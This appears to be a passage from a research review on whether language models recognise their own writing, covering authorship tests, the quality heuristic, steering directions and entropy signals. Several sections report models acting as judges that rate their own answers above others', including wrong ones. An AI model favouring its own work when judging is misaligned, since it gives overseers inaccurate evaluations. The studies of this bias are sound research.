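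In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) tested ten models and found no consistent self-recognition. Borrowing the idea of a bank's security question, they asked each model to write 500 questions whose answers would show whether another copy of itself was replying. All ten models then answered a sample of the questions without knowing their purpose. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its maker, showed each model two, three or five of the remaining answers, and asked which was its own. They collected more than 45,000 choices from each model.

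One ingenious question asked for an invented entity with three unique attributes. It has no right answer, so a model aware of its own probabilities could use them to find its reply. Other questions invited models to look for the best answer instead of their own. For example, Gemini 1.0 Pro asked how many times the letter "e" occurs in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". The ten answers ranged from three to eight, and only GPT-4 gave the correct answer, three. A model looking for the best answer would pick GPT-4's, rather than the count it was itself likely to give.

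The results fit better with models choosing the answer they think is best than with models recognizing their own. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. Weaker models generally claimed stronger models' answers as their own. The ten models also roughly agreed on which models gave the best answers, and this ranking resembled public benchmark rankings except in where it placed GPT-4. When asked which answer they preferred instead of which they had written, the models chose in much the same way.

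Some models also had habits that made their answers easier to identify. Llama 3 70B often complimented the user, and Claude 3 Opus often began by saying that it was an AI and could not really do what the question asked. When answers were limited to 100 words, Opus identified 82% of its answers that had such a preamble, but 62% of those without a preamble or refusal. The corresponding figures for Llama 3 70B were 80% and 67%. Both models therefore did better than chance even without these cues. Recognizing one's own preambles may also be genuine self-recognition, but anyone who had read enough of Opus's answers could do the same.

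Davidson and colleagues suspect that the quality heuristic comes from post-training. Preference training repeatedly teaches a model which of several answers is better, so a model asked which answer it would write may pick the one it judges best. Different companies use large pools of human raters whose tastes probably overlap, which would explain why their models agree. When the researchers showed models answers to unrelated questions, which are harder to rank against each other, the shared preferences became much weaker, as this explanation predicts.

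### Separating recognition from quality

The quality heuristic could explain much of the summary experiment too. The 20 people Panickssery and colleagues hired to compare the summaries preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time, GPT-4's to Llama 2's 63%, and GPT-3.5's to Llama 2's 58%. If each model always claimed the better summary as its own, GPT-4 would do well and Llama 2 badly, which is roughly what happened. The heuristic doesn't explain as well why GPT-4 found Llama 2's summaries no easier to rule out than GPT-3.5's, even though people liked Llama 2's less.

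A simple formula shows what evidence could separate the two explanations. Davidson and colleagues treat each choice as a contest between noisy scores. Other models' answers get random scores centred on 0, the model's own answer gets a score centred on X, and the model picks the highest. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of picking its own answer out of two is

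P(own) = Φ(X / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With X = 0 the chance is 50%, and with X = 1 it is 76%.

X could come from recognition, quality, or both. Suppose X = r + d, where r is a bonus for text the model recognises as its own and d is how much better its answer seems than the other one. Take a strong model and a weak model that agree the strong model's answer is better by 1. If neither recognises its own text (r = 0), the strong model picks its own answer 76% of the time and the weak model 24%, which add up to 100%. If both get a recognition bonus of 0.5, the figures are 86% and 36%, which add up to 122%.

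For Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5, the sum was about 118%. Recognition could explain this, but so could GPT-3.5 being a less consistent judge. Random errors and position bias pull a model's score towards 50%, so they could have raised GPT-3.5's score from 12% to 30% without any recognition. They cannot push a score past 50%, so the clearest sign that something besides a shared view of quality affects the choices is when two models each pick their own text over the other's more than half the time.

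### Ten models and a thousand texts

In October 2025, Bai and colleagues tested ten newer models from eight developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model responded to 20 prompts, such as "Explain the importance of renewable energy in combating climate change", writing 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. This produced a collection of 1,000 texts at each length. In a yes-or-no test, each model read every text one at a time and said whether it had written it. In a ten-way test, each model chose the author from a list of the ten models.

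Mean accuracy on the yes-or-no test was 82.1% for short texts and 72.3% for long ones. Always answering "no" would have scored 90%, because other models had written 900 of the 1,000 texts. No model beat 90%, and most scored lower.

That comparison shows that the models did poorly on the task as Bai and colleagues scored it, but they may still have had some ability to recognise their own text. Balanced accuracy can give a very different result. The last two rows of this table are invented.

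| Behaviour | Own texts right (of 100) | Other texts right (of 900) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 900 | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Always "yes" | 100 | 0 | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Fair recognition | 60 | 720 | 78% | 70% | 35% |
| Weak recognition | 38 | 783 | 82.1% | 62.5% | 29.8% |

The "fair" model correctly classifies 60% of its own texts and 80% of the others, so its answers contain information about authorship. Its accuracy is still 12 points lower than that of a model that always answers "not mine" without reading the text, because it wrongly claims 180 of the 900 texts by other models.

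Bai and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision (the share of claimed texts that were the model's own) with recall (the share of its own texts that the model claimed). All ten models scored below 30%. But as the last row shows, a model could match the mean accuracy on short texts, score below 30% on F1, and still have a balanced accuracy of 62.5%. The two published measures therefore do not rule out weak recognition, which balanced accuracy would have shown directly.

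How often each model said "yes" suggests that many had hardly any ability to recognize their own text. GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never claimed a text, while GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of them. The least accurate model on the long texts scored 11.4%. It could only have scored that low by claiming nearly every text, and its balanced accuracy could not have been above 51%.

The ten-way test gives stronger evidence of failure because each model wrote a tenth of the texts, so any strategy that ignores the text, such as always giving the same answer, scores 10% on average. The models scored between 10% and 11%. The paper's introduction gives 10.3% for short texts and 10.9% for long ones, but its results section reverses these figures. With 10,000 guesses in each collection, a lead of nearly one percentage point might not be pure luck, but it would be too small to be of practical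 use.

The four GPT and Claude models received 94.0% of the guesses for short texts and 97.7% for long ones, although they had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it was right only about its own texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. Favouring GPT and Claude does not fully explain the low accuracy, because a model that chose only among those four could still have scored 40% if it had told their texts apart.

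Bai and colleagues checked whether the models did not know what the names on the list referred to. They asked each model who it was, which nearly all could answer, and then asked it to identify the others from their technical names. All ten consistently placed Claude and DeepSeek in the right family, and most did well on GPT, Gemini and Qwen. GLM was the least familiar. The models therefore generally had the factual knowledge but could not connect it to the text they were judging. Telling them in advance which ten models might have written the text helped very little.

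In their written reasoning, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM often described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as top-tier and associated good writing with them. This suggests that the guesses came from a version of the quality heuristic in which a model attributes good texts to famous models. This heuristic would lead GPT-4.1 to claim good texts and Qwen to deny writing them. It might also explain GLM's many false claims of authorship, since GLM sometimes believed it was Claude.

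These results come from asking models from 2025 to name which of ten specific models wrote a text. They don't show that authorship is undetectable or that newer models would fail, since the best models did well when Desai and colleagues later asked them to name the lab.

### Changing the test

St. Amand and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences in test design could explain why earlier results disagreed. They ran 21 models from seven developers, and ran three of the models both with and without written reasoning. The models answered 250 prompts asking for summaries of how-to articles, replies to everyday chat requests, answers to safety-sensitive questions, and code. The researchers then showed the models answers singly or in pairs, either inside a user message or in earlier Assistant turns. Thirteen of the models took every version of the test.

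Models had higher median scores, and a much wider spread of scores, when judging pairs of texts than when judging single texts. With pairs in a user message, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 80% or more on all four kinds of text, and Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored well below 50% on several kinds. With single texts, most models scored close to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to eighth, and Qwen from third to twelfth.

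A pair gives the model about twice as much text and lets it compare the two styles directly. It also makes the quality heuristic easier to apply. To measure the heuristic, St. Amand and colleagues repeated the test but asked which answer was better instead of which was the model's own. In pairs, the two sets of results were closely related, with an R² between 0.61 and 0.89 depending on the kind of text. R² is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line fit to the other explains. With single texts it ranged from 0.04 to 0.75, partly because scores bunched near 50% leave little variation to explain.

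They also compared accuracy with each model's Elo score on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In the pairs test with user messages, accuracy rose by 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points the judging model scored above the other author. Under the Elo formula, voters prefer a model to one rated 100 points lower 64% of the time, which is 14 percentage points above an even split. The slope is therefore about what we would expect if the judging models claimed as their own whichever answer a typical voter would prefer.

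If that were all they did, they would score 50% against authors with the same rating as themselves. The researchers estimated this score for each judge from its results against all the other authors. They fitted the line

accuracy = a + b × (judge's Elo − author's Elo),

using the same slope b for every judge but a separate a for each one. When the ratings are equal, the last term vanishes and the predicted accuracy is a. It was above 50% for 21 of the 23 judges in the user-message pairs test, and clearly so for 17 of them. (A model tested with and without reasoning counts as two judges, and one model had no Elo score.)

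| Predicted accuracy against an equally rated author | Pairs, user message | Single, user message | Pairs, Assistant turns | Single, Assistant turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% | 72% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% | 52% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44% | 46% | 51% | 51% |
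| Average of all judges | 60% | 54% | 60% | 52% |

The test format can reverse the ranking of two models. When the texts are in user messages, Qwen beats GPT-4.1 by 25 points with pairs but loses to it by 9 with single texts. Putting the answers in Assistant turns barely changed the average for pairs, but it nearly eliminated the recognition that remained with single texts.

The choice of rival matters just as much. With a slope of 15 percentage points per 100 Elo points, GPT-4.1 would score about 68% in the user-message pairs test against a rival rated 100 Elo points below it and about 38% against one rated 100 Elo points above. Two experimenters who chose different rivals could therefore accurately report opposite results, one that GPT-4.1 recognises itself and the other that it prefers to claim other models' work.

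Differences between the tests explain much of the earlier dispute. Panickssery and colleagues got their best result by giving pairs of texts to the strongest of their three models. Davidson and colleagues made weak models choose between their own answers and those of much stronger ones. Bai and colleagues showed single texts, a format in which most models have little ability, and compared the models' results with a baseline that rewarded saying "no". All three sets of results could be right for the test that produced them.

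There is good evidence that something besides quality is involved, but it has limits. Arena scores are averages over many kinds of request, so two equally rated models may still differ in how well they summarise or write code. When St. Amand and colleagues looked only at pairs of models within 20 Elo points of each other, some judges still did better than chance, but few comparisons remained, and many were between models from the same company. They did not control for the length or correctness of the answers. Some texts also contained obvious clues. For example, GPT-OSS 120B refused most of the safety-sensitive questions, so a refusal was a strong hint that it was the author.

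### Recognition or taste

Two models with equal Elo scores write answers that people like equally, but the models may rate those answers differently. Training a model to write long answers with many headings may also train it to rate such answers highly. It would then rate its own answer above an equally rated rival's, and the quality heuristic, which is to claim the better answer, would lead it to choose correctly without recognising its own text. A score above 50% against an equally rated author therefore can't be explained by a ranking of quality that every model shares with human voters, but it could still be explained by the model's own ratings.

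To separate recognition from taste, researchers could compare how often a model claims its own text with how often it prefers that text, in both cases against authors of equal rating. If the model claimed its text more often than it preferred it, taste could not fully explain the claims. St. Amand and colleagues estimated equal-rating scores only for recognition. In the 2024 summary experiment, GPT-4 gave its own CNN summaries a higher probability when asked which it preferred (0.91) than when asked which it had written (0.75), so taste could account for that result.

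Panickssery and colleagues suggest the reverse, that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. When they labelled each XSUM summary with its true author, GPT-4's preference for its own was 0.73. Swapping the labels lowered this to 0.32, so GPT-4 then favoured the summary labelled as its own. On CNN summaries, though, swapping the labels only lowered the preference from 0.94 to 0.89. Labels can evidently change a judgement, but GPT-4's preference for its own CNN summaries came mostly from the text. Both this group and St. Amand and colleagues found that training models to recognise their own text could make them prefer it more.

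Later work on AI judges supports a role for authorship but does not settle how large it is. In one experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models judged selections that they or other models had made, so there was no writing style to recognise. Self-preference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. When the researchers added labels giving the author as "self" or "other", the labels affected the judges' ratings.

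*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine judges to identify their own outputs, and found stronger self-preference for the ones they correctly claimed. The study also tested whether judges simply favour text they find unsurprising. Among the outputs each judge found least surprising, self-preference remained clear on coding problems but almost vanished on health questions. The link between recognition and self-preference is suggestive, but the quality heuristic could also produce it, because a judge that considered one of its outputs especially good would be more likely both to claim it and to score it generously.

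*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested models as judges of medical answers and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced this bias. The judges may have recognised their own style before being told, or they may have favoured it without recognising it. In either case, hiding the author's name does little to make a model a fair judge of its own work.

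Self-preference is hard to measure, since a judge may pick its own wrong answer only because the problem is hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this by comparing how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks an equally wrong one from a model of similar ability. If those rates were 40% and 35%, only the difference of five percentage points would count as self-preference. Authorship tests need a similar control, since a model that labels its own text as its own 70% of the time might also label a similar model's text as its own 65% of the time.

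The 2024 dispute about scores is thus largely resolved, but it is still unclear what the models are doing. Most of the models that St. Amand and colleagues tested pick their own text from a pair more often than its general quality would predict, and a few do so by a wide margin. Nobody has yet shown with a behavioural test how much of this difference comes from recognition and how much from a preference for their own style.

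### Finding someone else's passage

In a different kind of test, a model has to find the part of a text that it did not write. Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (2025), took inspiration from the mirror test, in which researchers put a mark on an animal and watch whether it notices the mark in its reflection. One model wrote a story, another model (or sometimes the same one) rewrote part of it, and the first model then had to find the changed part. The researchers used six models and 36,000 stories.

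The models consistently did better than chance, but by very different amounts depending on the story's author and editor. Detection was also asymmetric, so model A might easily find model B's edits while B struggled to find A's. Accuracy was lower in longer stories and for changes near the beginning or end. Some drop with length is expected if longer stories offer more passages to choose from, since a random guess is right one time in five with five passages and one in ten with ten.

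This design makes the quality heuristic less useful. A model that claimed the best writing as its own would pick the weakest passage as the edit, which works only if the editor writes worse than the author. The model might still succeed without recognising its own writing, because an edit can leave a break in style or plot that any careful reader would notice. To show that the author had an advantage, the researchers would need to give the same stories to a model that had written neither part. The cases in which a model edited its own story offer another check. If it found those edits as easily as another model's, it was probably noticing the break rather than an unfamiliar style.

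In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026), software replaces every "the" in a model's answer with another word, such as a randomly chosen noun, while the model is still writing it. The test measures, in 19 models with publicly available weights, how the model's confidence changes and whether it comments on the odd word. This setup lets the model compare each word with the one it was about to write. But "the" is so predictable in English that a reader who had written none of the answer would notice the change too.

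## What models use internally to judge authorship

Authorship tests show which text a model picks, but not why. If the model's weights are public, researchers can also examine the computation that led to the choice.

A model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, it represents the token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Each list is a point in a high-dimensional space, so the average difference between two groups of activations gives a direction in that space. Researchers can measure how far a token's activations lie along this direction. They can also add the direction to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering. If steering changes the model's answer, the direction can affect that answer, though the model may not normally rely on it.

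### A direction that controls claims of authorship

Ackerman and Panickssery looked for a direction of this kind in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model's texts were mostly longer than the human ones, and the model used length as a cue, so they trimmed all texts to the same length. The model could then no longer reliably tell its own news summaries from those of other chat models, just as it had failed to with SAD continuations. They therefore built the direction from the model's texts and human texts.

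They started with 734 pairs, each with one text by the model and one by a person, that the model had already judged correctly and confidently. They asked about each text again, this time with "A" and "B" standing for answers such as "Me" and "Someone else", and kept the 290 pairs for which the model got both texts right. The direction v is the difference between the average activations:

v = mean(own text) − mean(human text).

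This difference might partly reflect tendencies to answer "A", "yes" or "I", so they measured those tendencies with unrelated prompts and subtracted that component from v.

Steering with v was most effective at layers 14 to 16 of the model's 32. At the right strength, adding v made the model claim to have written every text, including the human ones, and subtracting v made it deny writing any of them. On an unrelated question about people's names, adding v at layer 16 had no effect and subtracting it had a modest one, so v does not simply make the model agree. Removing v from the activations reduced the model's claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who had written the text.

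Ackerman and Panickssery also added v only to the tokens of the text being judged, not at the point where the model answers. This too made the model claim or deny single texts, and it made the model switch its choice between paired texts. They conclude that v affects how the model perceives a text. However, the added signal may have carried over from the text to the answer, since later tokens draw on the activations of earlier ones. The model would then claim the text without assessing its style differently.

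The direction has much less influence on whether the model answers correctly. When the researchers removed v from the text tokens, the probability of the correct answer fell in 56% to 58% of single-text trials and 53% to 56% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected if removal had no effect. The direction therefore controls how readily the model claims a text as its own but provides only a little of the evidence for that claim. It also represents more than authorship. With v added, the model answered that it was Optimus Prime, which the question described as a humanoid robot developed by Tesla.

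The texts furthest along v were cheerful and supportive, such as advice to take things one step at a time, while those at the opposite end were rude or technical. In layers 4 to 6, the model's own text lay further along v than human text did, even in the base model and when nobody had asked about authorship. A text's position along v correlated with the answer only in the chat model, and the correlations were between 0.11 and 0.15 in size, which accounts for 1% to 2% of the variation. The chat model seems to have learned to connect a friendly assistant's style with the word "me", which would explain why it confuses its own text with other assistants' text.

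*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) later used the same contrast method to find a direction that changes self-preference.

### Why text probability predicted the answers poorly

A model could also judge authorship by how predictable it finds a text. This is measured by perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprise per token, so lower perplexity means a more predictable text. Ackerman and Panickssery compared Llama's perplexity on its own text and on the matching human text, then checked whether the comparison predicted which text Llama claimed as its own.

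| Source of the texts | Own perplexity ÷ human perplexity (median) | Pairs in which own text was more predictable | Correlation of this ratio with claiming own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN summaries | 0.53 | 80% | 0.04 |
| XSUM summaries | 0.91 | 54% | −0.01 |
| Dolly (Wikipedia tasks) | 0.74 | 64% | 0.06 |
| SAD continuations | 0.11 | 99% | −0.04 |

These correlations are all close to zero. If a model relied on perplexity, the correlation would be clearly negative, because its confidence in identifying its own text would rise as the ratio fell. On the SAD continuations, the median ratio of 0.11 means that Llama's own text was about 2.2 nats less surprising per token (ln 0.11 = −2.2). Always choosing the more predictable text would have been right 99% of the time, but Llama did not follow this rule. In most of the comparisons, including those with other models' text, Llama did worse than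 the rule would have.

The model's answers ignore these probabilities even though it computes them while reading. Answering a question about a text is a new task, and nothing in ordinary training requires the model to consult the probabilities for it. The same separation appears with grammar. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* compared the probability a model gives a sentence with its answer when asked if the sentence is grammatical, and found no sign that the answers drew on the model's own probabilities in particular. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) suggests that models use different parts of their knowledge of language to give such answers and to write.

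Llama identified the authorship of XSUM summaries correctly 61% of the time when it was also shown the news article and the instructions, but only 41% of the time when it was shown the summary alone, which is worse than guessing. In a single sentence, the writer's choice of facts may be more informative than the style, and a reader can judge that choice only by seeing the article. Removing the context made no difference on the longer SAD texts.

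### Lower entropy on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey measured how confidently a model predicts the next token as it reads different writers, without asking about authorship. Five chat models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B, DeepSeek 67B and Yi 1.5 34B) answered the same 20 questions, such as "What causes thunder and lightning?". Each model then read all five sets of answers, placed in the Assistant's turn, while the researchers recorded the average entropy of its predictions.

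Five models each read text written by all five, which gives 25 entropy measurements. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text, which would happen by chance once in 3,125 times (5⁵). If one model simply wrote predictable prose, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's text. The result also held when all five models wrote and read as pirates or as scientists.

The difference is much smaller than some of the paper's figures suggest. Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages, but these texts differ in format and subject as well as in author. When only the author varied, the largest models' entropy was about 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own text, and the difference was smaller or absent in small models. Llama also had lower entropy on its own text when the text appeared in a user message or without any chat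 format, although the Assistant format increased the difference. The base version of Llama showed no such difference on the same texts, but the chat version had written them, which weakens the comparison.

Models seem to judge authorship partly by an internal signal of surprise. G. and Lindsey grouped Llama's activations by how surprising the latest token was and averaged the activations within each group. The averages formed an orderly curve from low to high surprise. Steering the model towards the high end of the curve made its next prediction less certain, and steering it towards the low end had the opposite effect.

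Steering across a range of 0.93 nats on a similar curve for entropy moved the model's actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web pages. The activations therefore contain a readable record of the model's uncertainty that has little influence on the uncertainty itself, so finding information in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it.

To measure the effect of surprise more exactly, the researchers held a context fixed, added a single token, and recorded the entropy before and after. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the most likely to quite unlikely ones, and fitted

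ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β.

Here H is the entropy before the new token, S is the surprise of that token, and ΔH is the change in entropy that follows. The fraction (S − H) / H is the excess surprise, which is how much more surprising the token was than expected. The coefficient a measures how strongly entropy responds to excess surprise, and β is the change when the token is exactly as surprising as expected.

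Suppose that a is 0.3, β is −0.4 and H is 1 nat (these values are invented). A token with a surprise of 1 nat has no excess surprise, so entropy falls by 40%, to 0.6 nats. A token with a surprise of 3 nats has an excess of 2, so the change is 0.3 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.2, and entropy rises by 20%, to 1.2 nats.

The value of a was similar for the chat model in a chat, the chat model reading web pages, and the base model reading web pages. However, β was close to zero for both models on web pages and strongly negative in chats, so in a chat the model becomes more certain even after a token that was no less surprising than expected. The chat measurements came from the start of the reply, and entropy could not keep falling at that rate through a long reply without almost reaching zero.

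The equation suggests how a gap between authors could arise. The excess averages zero on tokens that the model samples itself. Another writer more often chooses words to which the model assigned low probability, which adds excess surprise and keeps entropy higher. Even the base model responds to surprise this way, so this part of the effect doesn't require a special mechanism for self-recognition.

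### Whether lower entropy amounts to recognition

G. and Lindsey call the effect implicit recognition. The term is fair if it means that the model behaves differently on its own text and an observer could use the difference to identify the author. But this difference doesn't show that the model represents the text as its own. Someone might read their own handwriting faster than other people's without noticing whose it was, and an observer timing them could still identify the writer.

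Familiarity might therefore explain the result. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that models rated low-perplexity text higher than human judges did, whether or not the models had written it. On this account, a model favours its own text only because that text is usually the most familiar to it. The five-by-five comparison can't rule out the same explanation for entropy. Ruling it out would require text by another author that the model finds just as predictable as its own.

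Two other results from G. and Lindsey suggest that models judge authorship by more than familiar wording. The first comes from the haggis test, in which the same opening words followed either the specific request that had produced them or a vaguer one. For haggis and seven other topics, the rest of the reply had higher entropy after the vague request. The base model had lower entropy after the vague request, which counts against the explanation that vague requests leave more to decide.

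The chat model seems to have chosen a topic before it began writing, so an opening about haggis conflicted with its plan. In 50 attempts at each vague request, it wrote about far fewer topics than the base model did. This fits Lindsey's evidence that a model can check its words against what it intended to write.

G. and Lindsey also found that Llama represented surprise and entropy differently depending on the text. They gave it conversations in which the Assistant's turns were either its own or came from Qwen 2.5 3B. For each quantity, the curves in the two cases lay in nearly perpendicular directions. This might be a sign that Llama distinguishes its own turns from someone else's, but it might also reflect differences in quality between a model with 70 billion weights and one with 3 billion.

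G. and Lindsey suggest that implicit and explicit recognition use different mechanisms, because the model's verbal reports of a prefill did not depend on the entropy and surprise signals. This would reconcile their results with the finding that Llama 3 8B did not use perplexity to answer authorship questions. Later work on the 70-billion-parameter Llama found a closer connection between entropy and explicit claims.

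### Judging authorship in character

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct about authorship while it played different characters. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. It then judged the summaries as each of those personas and as the ordinary Assistant. For each pair of writer and judge, G. recorded the average probability the model gave to "Me" when asked who had written the summary.

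Each persona was the most likely to claim the summaries it had written, with an average probability of 0.78. The Assistant claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with only 0.05, although the same weights had generated both. Distinctive characters often claimed each other's work, but not equally. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with 0.30.

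For the Assistant's own judgements, a quantity called the entropy gap predicted the answers well. For text written by a persona, it is

entropy gap = H(Assistant reading the text) − H(persona reading the text),

where each H is the average entropy per token. If the Assistant's predictions on pirate text averaged 1.0 nat and the pirate's averaged 0.6, the gap would be 0.4 nats. Across the 22 personas, the correlation between the gap and the Assistant's claims was −0.81, so the Assistant rarely claimed text that its author found much easier to predict than it did.

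The correlation doesn't mean that the Assistant calculates this gap, because the second term comes from running the model again with instructions to be the pirate, and the Assistant has no access to that run when it judges a text. The gap may just measure how unusual a character's style is. The distance between the persona's activations and the Assistant's predicted the claims slightly better, with a correlation of −0.88. This distance was measured from the instructions alone, before any summary appeared.

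The same gap, calculated between the judge and the writer, worked for judges that resemble the Assistant. For the professor the correlation was again −0.81. It failed for distinctive judges such as the pirate, the dragon and Shakespeare. What predicted their answers better was a comparison with the Assistant, even though the Assistant was neither judge nor writer:

advantage = H(Assistant reading the text) − H(judge reading the text).

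The pirate tends to claim text as its own when it can predict that text more confidently than the Assistant can. Dragon text could meet that condition without sounding much like a pirate, because the Assistant assigns low probability to both characters' text. The rule also allows for asymmetry, because the pirate's advantage over the Assistant on dragon text need not equal the dragon's advantage on pirate text.

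G. then replaced the Assistant in this formula with each of the other personas. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the Assistant was among the three best of the 23 possible standards, and no other persona did as well overall. A plausible reason is that a model told to be a pirate has only two characters readily available, the pirate from its instructions and the Assistant from post-training. The prompt doesn't mention other personas, such as a dragon, so the Assistant would be the alternative author in the likelihood-ratio test.

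G. presents this explanation as speculation, and the formulas leave much unexplained. When G. chose a formula for each judge by its distance from the Assistant and fitted it on the other judges, the predictions correlated with the actual answers at 0.47. The theory also explains little about the most important judge, the Assistant, because its advantage over itself is always zero. When G. tried the base model as the standard for judges resembling the Assistant, the base model ranked between 11th and 19th.

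The ordinary Assistant denies writing famous human texts despite their very low entropy, which counts against any simple rule based on entropy. It may know who wrote them, since G. found that it was good at identifying famous authors from short extracts.

The Assistant also claimed summaries by its own base model about as confidently as its own, which it claimed with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88. Most authorship tests would count those claims as errors, because the base model has different weights. G. suggests that the Assistant accepts anything it could have produced. A plain one-sentence summary may offer few signs of which version wrote it, and there were only about 30 summaries of each kind. Still, the result shows that a model can reject human text with near certainty without being able to identify precisely which texts are its own.

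Steering showed that entropy can affect a model's explicit claims of authorship. G. found a direction in the first 29 layers that tracks the entropy of upcoming predictions. Pushing all activations towards low entropy raised the probability of "Me" to about 0.99 for both the model's own summaries and human ones. Pushing them towards high entropy lowered it to about 0.05 for both. Like the direction in the smaller Llama, this one controls how readily the model claims text but doesn't make it better at distinguishing authors.

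Unexpectedly, steering only the text before the summary towards low entropy raised the model's claims of authorship on human summaries from 0.16 to 0.71. Steering only the summary never made the model claim human text as its own, and strong steering in either direction made it deny writing its own summaries. If the model judged a summary by its uncertainty at each word, low-entropy steering on the summary should have increased its claims. G. suggests that the model instead keeps a running average of uncertainty over the context. Steering the earlier text may also change the model's expectations about who probably wrote the summary before it processes any of it.

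### Information that does not reach the answer

Zhou and colleagues had three models with about 8 billion parameters judge the authorship of one text at a time. The models' average accuracies were 39%, 49% and 49%. Yet in the last layer of Qwen3-8B, the activations for its own text and for other writers' text formed clearly separate clusters. The researchers used labelled examples to find 64 directions typical of a model's own text and 64 typical of other text. They assigned each new text to the set that better matched its activations, then pushed the activations towards the corresponding answer. Accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen3-8B, 66% for Llama 3.1 8B and 88% for a DeepSeek model based on Qwen.

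These figures measure how accurately an added classifier predicted authorship from the models' activations. They do not show that the models learned to recognise themselves, because the classifier's output determined each answer and the researchers then forced the model to give it. A classifier trained on the words alone might have done just as well.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the information disappears when the model converts its last activations into token probabilities, since this step compresses them. That explanation is weak, because a yes-or-no answer needs only one bit of information and these models choose among more than 100,000 tokens. A better explanation would show why the model does not connect the difference it has registered to the words "yes" and "no".

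Information about authorship can be easy to extract from a model's activations. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) averaged a model's middle-layer activations over a summary of one or two sentences and trained a linear classifier to separate the model's summaries from human ones. Without the article or the prompt, the classifier scored a random summary by the model above a random human one about 99% of the time for each of four models, compared with 50% for guessing.

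Perplexity was nearly as accurate as the activation classifier when the model was given the prompt, at 97% or more. Without the prompt, its accuracy fell to between 47% and 52% for the three Llama models and to 32% for Ministral 3 8B, for which the human summaries were more predictable than its own. The activations therefore contain evidence of authorship that perplexity doesn't capture. By contrast, Llama 3 8B's answers were only 41% accurate on similar BBC summaries without context. However, the classifier only had to distinguish the models' summaries from human ones, so it may have detected AI writing in general.

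Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested how much such a result depends on the model. Models from six families, with 4 to 12 billion weights, judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts, not whether they had written the texts themselves. Laubrock measured performance as d′, roughly the distance in standard deviations between the two groups' average scores. A d′ of zero means no ability to separate the groups, and a negative value means the scores are in the wrong order.

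For short chat messages, classifiers trained on the models' activations had a median d′ of 1.35, but a classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs reached 1.73. On newspaper articles and textbook summaries, word counts did at least as well as the activations. A model's activations will contain traces of authorship if the words do, so decoding the author from the activations is poor evidence of self-knowledge.

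The models used this information badly in their answers. Many had a d′ near zero, and the chat version of Qwen3-8B scored −1.30 on newspaper articles, meaning it gave more weight to "AI" for human articles than for AI ones. A general reluctance to answer "AI" would lower the scores of all the texts alike, so it could not cause this. On the chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI writing, although the AI messages in that collection used more verbs. The models usually improved when Laubrock gave them 16 labelled examples, which suggests that part of the problem was a mistaken idea of how AI text looks.

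Laubrock also tested larger models on text they had written. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the AI chat messages, often with instructions to imitate particular students, and later labelled at most 7% and 14% of their own messages as AI, respectively. Opus's confidence ratings showed an ability to distinguish AI from human messages that was mostly missing from its labels. Depending on the prompt, the ratings ranked an AI message above a human one 69% to 90% of the time.

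Laubrock copied activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models to find where the information is lost. On textbook summaries, copying the activations of the text made no difference from layer 14 of 32 onwards. Copying those of the question and answer prompt that followed the text transferred the difference between the versions. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how the models use the text when processing the question, well before the last layer, where Zhou and colleagues locate the loss. Li and colleagues found a related gap for conversation roles: six models internally mark their own messages but do not recognise them when asked.

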